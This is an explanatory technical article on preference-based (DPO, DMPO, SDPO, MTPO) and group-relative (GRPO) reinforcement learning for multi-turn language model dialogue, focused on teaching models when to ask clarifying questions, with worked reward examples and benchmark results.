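# Preference-based and group-relative reinforcement learning for multi-turn language model tasks

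## Why language models answer when they should ask

Developers train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate good replies, and then to produce replies that score well by some measure. Much of the early work dealt with one request and one reply at a time, as Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in the survey *Beyond Single-Turn*. But in ordinary use, people arrive with half-formed requests, and what a model writes early in a conversation affects what it reads later.

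Two families of methods train models for such conversations. Preference-based methods, chiefly direct preference optimisation (DPO), learn from pairs of replies or conversations in which a person or program has marked one as better. Group-relative methods, chiefly group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample several conversations for one task and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Writers often class both as reinforcement learning (learning by trial and score), but DPO uses a supervised loss, which fits the model to labelled pairs much as one would train a classifier.

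A model asks a clarifying question to learn what the user wants before it answers. Such questions are difficult for both preference-based and group-relative methods because their whole benefit comes after the message that contains them.

### The jacket example

A customer looks at a shop display and types "What size is that jacket?" If only one jacket is in view, the assistant can answer. If there are several, it can guess or ask which one the customer means. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) assigns rewards to these options in an experiment with shopping dialogues: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.1 for each question. A reward is a number that the training procedure uses as a measure of how well things went.

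A turn is one message from the model and the reply it gets. A trajectory is a whole conversation, from the first request to the end, and its interaction length is the number of turns. Response length is the length of a single message in tokens (word pieces), and it can change independently of interaction length. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next message. In the survey's notation, a trajectory is $\tau = (q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_T, r_T)$, where $q_t$ is what the model reads at step $t$ and $r_t$ is its response. In its simplest form, the policy is $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the conversation up to that point and $\theta$ represents the model's adjustable weights. In a live conversation, $q_{t+1}$ depends on $r_t$. For example, a customer who reads "Left rail or right rail?" types something different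 from one who reads "Medium."

Suppose the customer might mean any of $n$ jackets and the assistant has no clue which. A blind guess is right with probability $1/n$, so on average it is worth

$$\frac{1}{n}(+1) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)(-1) = \frac{2}{n} - 1.$$

With two jackets, guessing earns 0 on average, whereas asking one question that separates them and then answering correctly earns 0.9. With a single jacket, there is nothing to find out, so answering immediately earns 1 and asking first earns 0.9. A policy that always asks is therefore also wrong, but it loses only 0.1 when there is one jacket, while a policy that always answers loses 0.9 when there are two.

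With four jackets, two on each of two rails, each question can halve the set. Guessing at once is worth −0.5, asking one question and then guessing is worth −0.1, and asking two questions and then answering is worth 0.8. Because the second question adds more than the first (0.9 against 0.4), anyone who looks only one question ahead can wrongly decide not to ask when the penalty per question is higher. At a penalty of 0.6, guessing at once is still worth −0.5 and one question and a guess is worth −0.6, so asking looks worse than guessing, even though two questions and an answer are worth −0.2.

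Here are four conversations that a half-trained policy might produce in the four-jacket case, with questions back at 0.1:

| Conversation | What the assistant does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Asks which rail, asks which end of it, answers correctly | 0.8 |
| B | Asks which rail, guesses between the two jackets left, is right | 0.9 |
| C | Asks which rail, guesses between the two jackets left, is wrong | −1.1 |
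| D | Answers at once, is wrong | −1.0 |

B scores higher than A because it was lucky, although A followed the better plan. C followed the same plan as B without the luck, and their scores average −0.1, which is the plan's expected score. C also scores below D, though C asked a sensible question. Working out which turns of a trajectory caused its result is called credit assignment, and a handful of sampled conversations can easily give the wrong impression.

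Training on this game also requires a user simulator, a program that supplies the user's side of the conversation, to play the customer thousands of times. Khebour and Krishnaswamy use a script that returns the true value of whatever attribute the question names, but more often the simulator is another language model.

Before any learning from rewards, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example replies, here taken from conversations in which the assistant asked twice and then answered. SFT can teach the format and much of the habit. But Khebour and Krishnaswamy note that its loss, the number that training reduces, counts a needless question and a wrong answer the same way, as departures from the example. Under the payoffs above, a needless question lowers the reward by 0.1, while a wrong answer lowers it by 2, from +1 to −1. Learning from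 rewards can therefore treat the two mistakes differently. It can also lead the policy to produce strange text that happens to score well, so developers penalise the policy for moving too far from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model usually taken before this training stage.

### Why ordinary training favours the answer

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that models guess because of the way developers collect preference data. Annotators usually read the conversation so far and rank several candidates for the model's next message, without taking later turns into account. An annotator comparing "It's a medium" with "Do you mean the left rail or the right?" may well prefer the first because it seems complete, even though it guesses which rail the user means.

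Even careful annotators would face this difficulty, because the value of a question can depend on messages that nobody has written yet. In the four-jacket case, the question about the rail leads to −0.1 on average if the model then guesses, but 0.8 if it asks a second question and then answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore assign their labels only after a simulated user has replied and the model has answered.

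They offer the diagnosis as speculation. They show directly only that GPT-4 and Gemini, given a question about football, each replied as though the word had one meaning, and other causes could produce the same behaviour. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) takes up an argument by Kalai and colleagues that tests are to blame. Suppose a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, and a request could mean any of four jackets. A blind guess earns 0.25 on average and a clarifying question earns nothing, so the model that always guesses scores highest. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, someone scores the question as a failed answer.

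The study by Sadi and colleagues offers some accidental evidence that this happens to human raters. Two of its authors marked model replies against an answer key, using a rubric that treated pure requests for clarification as a separate outcome. They still labelled many such requests as incorrect, and in the sample that both of them scored, they agreed on that mistake in all 19 cases. After a later check, they recoded 247 replies. Marking against a key differs from ranking two replies, so I would not rely heavily on this evidence, but the error is in the direction that Zhang and colleagues would predict.

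### How often recent models ask

The jacket request is ambiguous because it could describe several jackets. A request can also be clear but lack a fact that the answer depends on, as when a patient asks for a diagnosis without saying how long the pain has lasted. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies missing facts. Its August 2026 benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

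In most of these problems, the model is missing $k$ facts, where $k$ is the smallest number of facts that guarantees an answer whatever their values. For example, if it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four jackets, $k = 2$. The model asks for one fact at a time, reads its value, and decides whether to ask again or answer, for up to ten turns. Each problem has several versions with the same starting information but different answers, so a model that always guesses the most likely answer will get some versions wrong.

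Huang and colleagues also record whether the model had gathered enough facts to settle the answer, separately from whether it answered correctly, because a model can guess correctly without those facts. On an older set of medical questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking picked the right option 58% to 69% of the time from a partial patient record with no chance to ask anything, compared with 86% to 91% from the full record.

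Their logic problems show the effect of missing facts most clearly:

| Model | Correct, k = 1 | Correct, k = 2 | Correct, k = 3 | Had enough facts, k = 3 | Questions asked, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 98.8% | 97.3% | 95.5% | 4.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.3% | 90.3% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 97.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 75.8% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 80.8% | 69.8% | 38.0% | 3.2 |
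| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 80.8% | 67.5% | 40.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 84.0% | 74.3% | 61.8% | 27.5% | 3.7 |

Accuracy falls for every model as $k$, the number of missing facts, rises. Between $k = 1$ and $k = 3$, GPT-5 loses under three points, while Gemini 3 Flash loses almost thirty. The targets are true-or-false statements, with a true and a false version of each problem, so random guessing is right half the time. If Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly whenever it had enough facts and guessed at random otherwise, it would score about 70% at $k = 3$, close to its actual 67.5%. The same calculation gives 69% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 69.8%. Nearly all of the fall therefore seems to come from stopping too early and guessing. Poor reasoning seems a less likely cause, because the open-weight models that Huang and colleagues gave all the missing facts solved between 80% and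 100% of these problems.

GPT-5 gets its high score partly by asking too much. In 81.5% of its conversations at $k = 3$, it kept asking after it had enough information. MT-InfoSeek doesn't penalise this, but the jacket payoffs would. Applying them to the published averages gives a mean reward at $k = 3$ of 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash. At $k = 1$, Gemini 3 Flash is slightly ahead, with 0.81 to GPT-5's 0.79. The models hadn't been told about any such penalty, so they had no reason to ask fewer questions, but whether a model asks well still depends on how large the penalty for each question is.

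Performance also depends on the subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro gathered enough facts in 38.0% of three-fact logic tasks but in 88.3% of three-fact tasks about which steady state a gene network would reach. On medical decision pathways with four missing facts and no irrelevant options, Gemini 3 Flash made the right recommendation more often than GPT-5 (79.3% against 69.6%).

Failure to notice missing information explains little of this behavior. When Huang and colleagues had models estimate how many facts a logic problem lacked, the models called it complete in only 0.6% of cases on average. But they tended to undercount. When two facts were missing, their estimates were too low more than four times as often as too high. In another trial at $k = 3$, the experimenters rejected any answer that came before the third question. The share of conversations in which the model gathered enough facts rose from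 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, while GPT-5-mini, which already rarely stopped short, showed no significant change. So at least some models can find the right questions when they are kept from answering early, which is encouraging for efforts to train them to ask.

The default prompts remind the model that its information may be insufficient. This probably makes the smaller models look better than they would in ordinary use, where customers do not add such a reminder. Without it, the share of logic conversations with enough facts fell by 14 points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and hardly changed for GPT-5-mini.

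Results are worse for requests closer to the jacket case. Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions and removed the subject of each, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026 they gave both versions to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the stripped questions, with little difference between models. They answered the rest, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% on the original questions to 52.0%. Only 5.7% of the answers to stripped questions named an assumption or mentioned the missing context, so a user would seldom have known that the model was guessing. The system prompt called for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged questions, and the reasoning models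 ran at their lowest effort setting.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer group of models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3) as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. An unclear goal cut the share of finished tasks by 57.2 percentage points. That figure overstates the damage, because agents that sensibly stopped to ask never got a reply, so their tasks counted as unfinished. Unclear rules about what the agent was allowed to do cut completion by only 2.1 points, but cut compliance with the intended rules by 73.0 points. How often the agents asked varied more with the harness, the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools, than with the model, so training is not the only way to change it.

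Knowing when to ask may not be enough either. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify missing information, and used it to determine when the model should ask. Across four open-weight models, this did not reliably beat ordinary generation, and most of the remaining gap came from how the models used the clarifications they received. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask for clarification either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They then used a multi-turn form of GRPO to train models on both when to ask and what to ask.

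## How preference pairs become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use people's choices between pairs of replies to train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce replies with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two stages with one. It showed that a given set of rewards can be calculated, up to a constant, from the best policy for those rewards, so a developer can train the policy directly on the pairs.

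### From choices to a loss

Let $x$ be a request, $y$ a reply, and $R(x,y)$ the reward for that reply (a capital letter, because $r_t$ already stands for a response). DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which gives every reply a hidden reward. A rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

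Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reply's reward is higher by 0.1, its chance is 52.5%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88.1%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every reply does not change these probabilities.

The policy should earn high rewards without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For one request, the objective is

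$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies, and $\beta$ is the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

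Putting both terms of the objective under one average gives $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The policy has no effect on $Z(x)$, so the objective is highest when the divergence is at its minimum of zero, which happens when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For the customer with two possible jackets, asking is worth 0.9 on average and guessing is worth 0. Suppose the reference model guesses 90% of the time and asks 10%. With $\beta = 1$, guessing gets a weight of $0.9 \times e^0 = 0.9$ and asking gets $0.1 \times e^{0.9} = 0.246$. Their sum, $Z$, is 1.146, so the best policy asks 21.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.3$, it asks 69.1% of the time.

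With real replies, nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log ratio is 0.764 for asking and −0.136 for guessing, and $\log Z$ is 0.136. Adding $\log Z$ to each log ratio gives the rewards of 0.9 and 0, but the log ratios already differ by 0.9. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards, $Z(x)$ cancels whenever both replies answer the same request.

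Rafailov and colleagues call $\hat{R}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ the implicit reward. For a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, the DPO loss is the negative log probability of the recorded choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{R}_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat{R}_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

Its gradient, which tells the optimiser how to change the weights $\theta$, is

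$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat{R}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{R}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Gradient descent on this loss makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ weights each pair, and it is large when the implicit rewards rank the rejected reply above the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, doubling the probability of the chosen reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the weight only from 0.5 to 0.465, so training on the pair continues to raise the chosen reply's relative probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could make a model produce meaningless text.

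*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler code and more stable training than RLHF. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time. It preferred summaries from a model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, 57% of the time. The models had at most six billion parameters, and each test scored a single reply.

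### What the policy learns from each jacket pair

A developer can apply the same loss to conversations by treating each one as a long reply. The log ratio of a conversation is then the sum of the log ratios of the assistant's messages. The sum excludes the customer's messages because neither the policy nor the reference model writes them.

In the four-jacket case, conversation A asked twice and answered correctly, B and C asked once and guessed (B was right, C was wrong), and D answered at once and was wrong. Suppose all four have the same customer, and A, B and C open with the same words. A program that labels pairs by score would produce these six:

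| Chosen over rejected | Gap in reward | What becomes more probable |
|---|---|---|
| B over C | 2.0 | Naming one jacket instead of another after the first question |
| B over D | 1.9 | Asking once and guessing, instead of answering at once |
| A over C | 1.9 | Asking a second question instead of guessing |
| A over D | 1.8 | Asking twice, instead of answering at once |
| B over A | 0.1 | Guessing instead of asking a second question |
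| D over C | 0.1 | Answering at once instead of asking |

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is zero. Each pair therefore has a loss of $-\ln \sigma(0) = \ln 2$, about 0.693, and a weight of one half. "B over A" counts as much as "B over C", although its reward gap is twenty times smaller, because the label records only which response scored higher.

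Repeated labels can show how far apart two responses' scores are. If many raters compared B with A and chose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, 52.5% of them would pick B, and the average loss would be lowest when the implicit rewards differed by 0.1. But a program that compares scores picks B every time, so the loss keeps falling as B's implicit reward rises further above that of the other response, whether that response is A or C.

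"B over C" has the largest gap, so a developer who pairs the best attempt with the worst would choose it. But it contains no information about whether to ask, because both conversations open with the same question and get the same reply, so the terms for that turn cancel. The policy learns only to name one jacket instead of another, even though the next customer may want the other one.

"A over D" encourages asking, because A opens with a question and D opens with an answer. "D over C" discourages it, because both conversations ended in a wrong answer and C also used a question. "B over A" discourages the second question, even though that question is what makes A's plan better than B's. If a developer used all six pairs once, two would encourage the first question and one would discourage it, so the choice of pairs largely decides what the policy learns.

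*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that, for a fixed set of possible replies, DPO has a single best policy determined by the preferences, the reference model, and the sampling strategy, which sets how often each reply enters a comparison. When the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly and every reply appears sometimes, the sampling strategy does not affect that policy. But labels that always favour the higher score do not fit the model, because under it no finite gap in reward makes a choice certain.

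### How much of a conversation to compare

Preference pairs can cover different amounts of a conversation. A turn-level pair has one history and two candidates for the next message, so the credit goes to a single decision. These pairs are hard to label. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, object, as Zhang and colleagues do, that a question's value depends on turns the rater has not seen.

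Comparing whole trajectories solves that problem, because the rater or program can see how each one ended. But it assigns credit less precisely, so training on "D over C" lowers the probability of C's sensible question along with its bad guess. Segment-level pairs cover a few consecutive turns, which may be enough to include the benefit of a question without the small talk around it.

Preference pairs longer than one turn also raise a mathematical difficulty. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that a conversation has a separate normalising term for every history. Two conversations have different histories once they diverge, so the normalising terms for one may not equal those for the other.

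The difficulty is narrower than this suggests. Let $V(h)$ be the value of history $h$, meaning the average reward still to come under the best policy, minus the penalty for leaving the reference model. Let $Q(h,r)$ be the corresponding value just after sending message $r$. For the best policy, the implicit reward of a message is $Q(h_t,r_t) - V(h_t)$. Here $V(h_t)$ does the job of $\beta \log Z$. With $R_t$ as the reward at turn $t$, adding up the turns gives

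$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t = V(h_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(r_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_t \mid h_t)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R_t + V(h_{t+1}) - Q(h_t,r_t)\big],$$

with $V(h_{T+1}) = 0$. The starting value $V(h_1)$ is the same for both conversations, so it cancels. The bracket compares what actually followed each message with what followed on average, which makes it a measure of luck. If every reply were predictable, the bracket would be zero and the summed DPO loss would be correct.

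*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) arrives at this condition for models that solve math problems with outside tools. Its multi-turn DPO loss is valid only when the conversation so far fully determines the next outside message. A program that always returns the same output for the same code meets this condition, but a customer with a particular jacket in mind does not, because their reply depends on details the conversation hasn't revealed.

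If the penalty for leaving the reference model is negligible, the jacket scores split as follows, counting the customer's verdict on the final answer as a reply:

| Conversation | Value of the best plan | Effect of the assistant's choices | Luck | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.8 | −0.9 | +1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| D | 0.8 | −1.3 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

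B and C each gave up 0.9 by guessing between two jackets instead of asking again. A made the best choices, B and C tied, and D made the worst. Labels based on the final score get two pairs wrong by preferring B to A and D to C. DPO can change only the assistant's messages, so it treats the effects of the customer's luck as effects of those messages.

### Direct multi-turn preference optimisation

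Shi and colleagues change the penalty so that one normalising term serves the whole conversation. Their method, direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO), uses the state-action occupancy measure $d^\pi(h,r)$. This is the share of the time that policy $\pi$ reaches history $h$ and sends message $r$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later turns count for less. DMPO penalises changes in this pattern of visits, where DPO penalises changes in the choice of message at each history. The ideal pattern has the same form as before:

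$$d^*(h,r) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\text{ref}}(h,r)\, e^{R(h,r)/\beta}.$$

Since the shares add up to one across all histories and messages, there is a single $Z$. But it appears once per turn, so a three-turn conversation accumulates more copies than a one-turn one. DMPO therefore divides each conversation's discounted total by the sum of its discounts. Each side's weights then add up to one, and $Z$ cancels.

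The probabilities of the user's replies cancel too, because they are the same for the policy and the reference model. What remains is the summed DPO loss with the log ratio at turn $t$ multiplied by

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-\gamma^{T-t+1}\big)}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three turns of conversation A get weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.30, from the first question to the final answer. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first turn matters and the loss becomes single-turn DPO. The weighting also means that shared turns may no longer cancel. If conversations of three and five turns have the same first two turns, the second turn gets a weight of 0.63 in the shorter conversation and 0.76 in the longer one.

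By dividing by length, DMPO changes the assumption about how people choose, making preference depend on average reward per turn instead of total reward. If two conversations each earn a total reward of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes four, raters should have no preference under the original model but should prefer the shorter one under DMPO. In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) criticise the division as unproven and add that DMPO applies the discount twice, because the occupancy measure already includes it.

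Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideal pattern of visits may be impossible to achieve, because a policy controls its own messages but not the replies. The ideal pattern might require customers to give convenient answers more often than they do. Shi and colleagues therefore call DMPO a good approximation and say that no loss can rigorously optimise the reward in every such environment.

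"Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents" tests DMPO on simulated shopping, elementary science experiments and household tasks. Each preference pair has an expert's trajectory as the chosen side and the model's own attempt as the rejected side. When the rejected attempts included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO scored higher in the other two, both on household tasks like those in training. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, DPO scored 0.474 and DMPO scored 0.433 on these tasks.

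With the meaningless attempts filtered out, using preference pairs improved scores much more than switching to the new loss, DMPO. On the shopping task, SFT scored 0.631. Exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), which applies the plain summed DPO loss to whole trajectories, scored 0.698, and DMPO scored 0.701. The difference between ETO and DMPO was clearer on science tasks like those in training, where ETO scored 0.685 and DMPO scored 0.724. DMPO's performance also suffered less when the rejected trajectories were long.

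*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to agents that work through the command line. Each pair contains a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring trajectory from the same environment, so it too records which one scored higher but not by how much.

### Choosing a segment

Ma and colleagues look for the part of a conversation that affected its outcome. Their method, segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO), trains models to play characters with private goals, such as the two sides of a negotiation. It starts from a conversation in which the trained model scored below 7 out of 10 for achieving its goal. GPT-4o picks a turn that mattered to the goal and could have gone better. The trained model then restarts from the history just before that turn and produces five new endings. If the best of the five scores higher than the original, it becomes the chosen conversation.

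GPT-4o next selects the stretch of the chosen conversation that accounts for its higher score, starting at the first turn that differs. The pipeline takes a stretch of equal length from the rejected conversation, and the loss sums the log ratios over only these turns. Because the two stretches are the same length, they have the same number of $Z$ terms, so DMPO's division is unnecessary.

The derivation is less rigorous than Ma and colleagues claim. They borrow the occupancy measure from DMPO, and the occupancy of a later turn contains the probabilities of all earlier messages. Substituting their formula would give the earliest turns of a segment the most weight. Their final loss weights all turns equally, which is reasonable but does not follow from the formula.

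Llama-3.1-8B was tested on SOTOPIA, a benchmark of social role-play in which GPT-4o rates each character's success from 0 to 10 and the effect on the characters' relationship from −5 to 5. In self-chat, the trained model plays both characters.

| Training | Pairs | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o | Relationship, self-chat | Relationship, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | 7.81 | 7.53 | 3.05 | 2.78 |
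| DPO | One turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| ETO | Whole conversation | 8.29 | 8.02 | 3.39 | 3.03 |
| DMPO | Same pairs as ETO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 3.37 | 2.98 |
| SDPO | Segment | 8.56 | 8.13 | 3.69 | 3.16 |

Results were similar for Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, a model from another family, with SDPO first on every measure. ETO and DMPO used identical pairs and got almost identical results, so the occupancy measure and the length normalisation added little here. SDPO used different data, because its chosen conversations restarted at the mistake while those for ETO and DMPO started from the beginning. Ma and colleagues removed that difference in a separate trial by using the restarted conversations throughout. Training on every turn after the mistake gave a self-chat goal score of 8.19, and training on only the selected segment raised it to 8.56.

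Longer segments did not always score higher in self-chat, where fixed segments of length 3 scored 8.40 and those of length 5 scored 8.34. Pairs with unequal segment lengths did worse, and training collapsed when the rejected segment was longer than the chosen one (3 against 1, or 5 against 3). Ma and colleagues attribute this to the leftover $Z$. But extra rejected messages also let the optimiser reduce the loss by making the rejected text less likely without making any good reply more likely, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

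The single-turn trial gives a practical reason to train on several turns at once. DPO changed the probabilities of the first differing message but barely affected those of later messages. A model trained this way to clarify could learn to ask a better question but handle the answer no better than before.

These results come from one test run, and GPT-4o helped both build the pairs and score the models. Three of the researchers reviewed 40 pairs and, on average, judged GPT-4o's choice of mistake correct in 27.3, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.

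Restarting at the mistake also reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. It leaves the other character less room to behave differently, which Ma and colleagues give as one of its advantages. In the jacket game, though, selecting the best of five endings would still favour lucky guesses. Suppose the model has already asked about the rail, and now guesses half the time and asks again half the time. Each ending has a one-in-four chance of being a correct guess, which scores 0.9, compared with 0.8 for asking again. With five endings, a lucky guess will therefore be the chosen ending 76% of the time.

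### Preferences between whole conversations

Averaging over many endings reduces the effect of luck more directly. Lang and colleagues do this with multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), which does not assume that every conversation has a hidden reward. A preference model takes two complete conversations with the same starting point and estimates the probability that one is better. The aim is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, called a Nash equilibrium in game theory. Such a policy exists even if preferences are circular, with one conversation preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

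To assign credit to a message, MTPO estimates how often conversations that continue from it beat fresh conversations by the current policy, and then subtracts the penalty for leaving the reference model. Call this $Q_k(h,r)$ for the policy after $k$ updates. The next policy is

$$\pi_{k+1}(r \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(r \mid h)^{\alpha\eta_k}\; \pi_k(r \mid h)^{1-\alpha\eta_k}\; e^{\eta_k Q_k(h,r)},$$

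where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\eta_k$ the size of the step. Messages that lead to winning conversations become more probable, and the first factor pulls the policy back towards the reference model. A clarifying question can earn credit this way even though its benefit arrives several turns later.

Lang and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. For conversations of at most $H$ turns, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $k$ updates is at most $32HB^2/\big(\alpha^2(k+1)\big)$, where $B$ bounds the size of $Q$. Ten times as many updates make the bound about ten times smaller. The proof covers the tabular case, in which the policy has a separate entry for every history and the values of $Q$ are exact. It does not apply to the version for language models, which estimates those values with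 a second network and drops a term that limits the change between updates.

Averaging doesn't recover the size of the differences if the preference model always picks the higher score. In the four-jacket case, asking twice always earns 0.8, while asking once and guessing earns 0.9 or −1.1 with equal chance. The guessing plan would win half of the comparisons even though its average reward is only −0.1. If the preference model used Bradley-Terry probabilities, the guessing plan would win about a third of them.

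The main experiment, Education Dialogue, has a teacher model explain a topic to a simulated student. The teacher does not know at the start whether the student prefers discussions, lectures or hands-on work. Gemini Ultra judged the conversations. One variant of MTPO computes the values of messages from a blend of the current policy and the reference model. With a 770-million-parameter policy, this variant won 91.4% of comparisons with SFT, 72.3% with RLHF on single turns and 71.2% with RLHF on whole conversations. With three billion parameters, its win rate against RLHF on whole conversations rose to 86.1%.

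Comparing whole conversations instead of single turns leaves much of that advantage unexplained. At 770 million parameters, RLHF with whole-conversation labels won only 54.8% of comparisons with RLHF on single-turn labels, though it won 82.0% at three billion. Lang and colleagues also tried judging single turns by continuing both candidates to the end of the conversation, similar to what Zhang and colleagues recommend for clarifying questions. With Flan-T5 XL as the judge, RLHF on these labels won 48.5% of comparisons with RLHF on labels given without continuing the conversation. Lang and colleagues suggest that such estimates go out of date as the policy changes. MTPO avoids this by sampling new conversations throughout training, so its results reflect both fresh data and a different form of preference.

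A second experiment had a known reward, the price that a simulated car dealer obtained. Reinforcement learning on the price itself reached 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 using preferences calculated from the true prices. When MTPO and RLHF learned from a fixed set of labelled pairs, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which should have suited RLHF. Because Lang and colleagues converted price gaps into probabilities before training, the pairs kept some information about the size of those gaps that a plain ranking would have lost.

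## How group-relative methods score a conversation

GRPO uses rewards directly, so it does not have to infer from a ranking how much better one response is than another. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a variant of PPO for training on mathematics problems. PPO needs a second network, called a value model or critic, that predicts the reward still to come at each token. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only after the last token and gives little information about the value of each earlier one. GRPO drops the critic and uses the average reward of several attempts at the same problem as its baseline.

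### From rewards to an update

The policy samples $G$ attempts at one task, and a program or reward model gives each attempt a reward $R_i$. The advantage of an attempt is its distance from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes the tokens of an above-average attempt more probable and those of a below-average attempt less probable. If attempt $i$ has $L_i$ tokens, the policy maximises the average over tasks of

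$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L_i}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,\ell}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,\ell},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,\ell}\Big].$$

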